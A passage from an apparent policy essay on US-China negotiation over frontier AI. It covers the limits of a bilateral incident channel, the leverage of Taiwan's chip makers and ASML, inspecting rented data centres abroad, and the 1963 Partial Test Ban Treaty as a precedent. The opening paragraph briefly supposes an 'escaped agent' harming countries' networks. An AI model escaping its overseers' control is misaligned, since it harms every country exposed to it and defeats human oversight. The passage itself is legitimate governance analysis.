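The objection is partly about fairness and partly practical. The Australian government, for example, didn't find out about June's Medicare breach until September, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped it. An escaped agent can harm any country with a computer network, and most of those countries have no such channel.

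A verified deal would also need other countries' help. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Europe therefore has more leverage than García Herrero's account suggests, at least over hardware. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so inspectors would have to visit data centres in countries that hadn't negotiated the deal. Taiwan's position is the most awkward, because its records would be essential for counting chips, but Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and would probably resist giving it a formal role.

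The United States and China can negotiate with each other faster than two hundred countries can, and no limit on frontier AI would have much effect without them. They could agree first and let others join, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did in 1963 with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. More than a hundred countries eventually joined, but China did not. It denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year.
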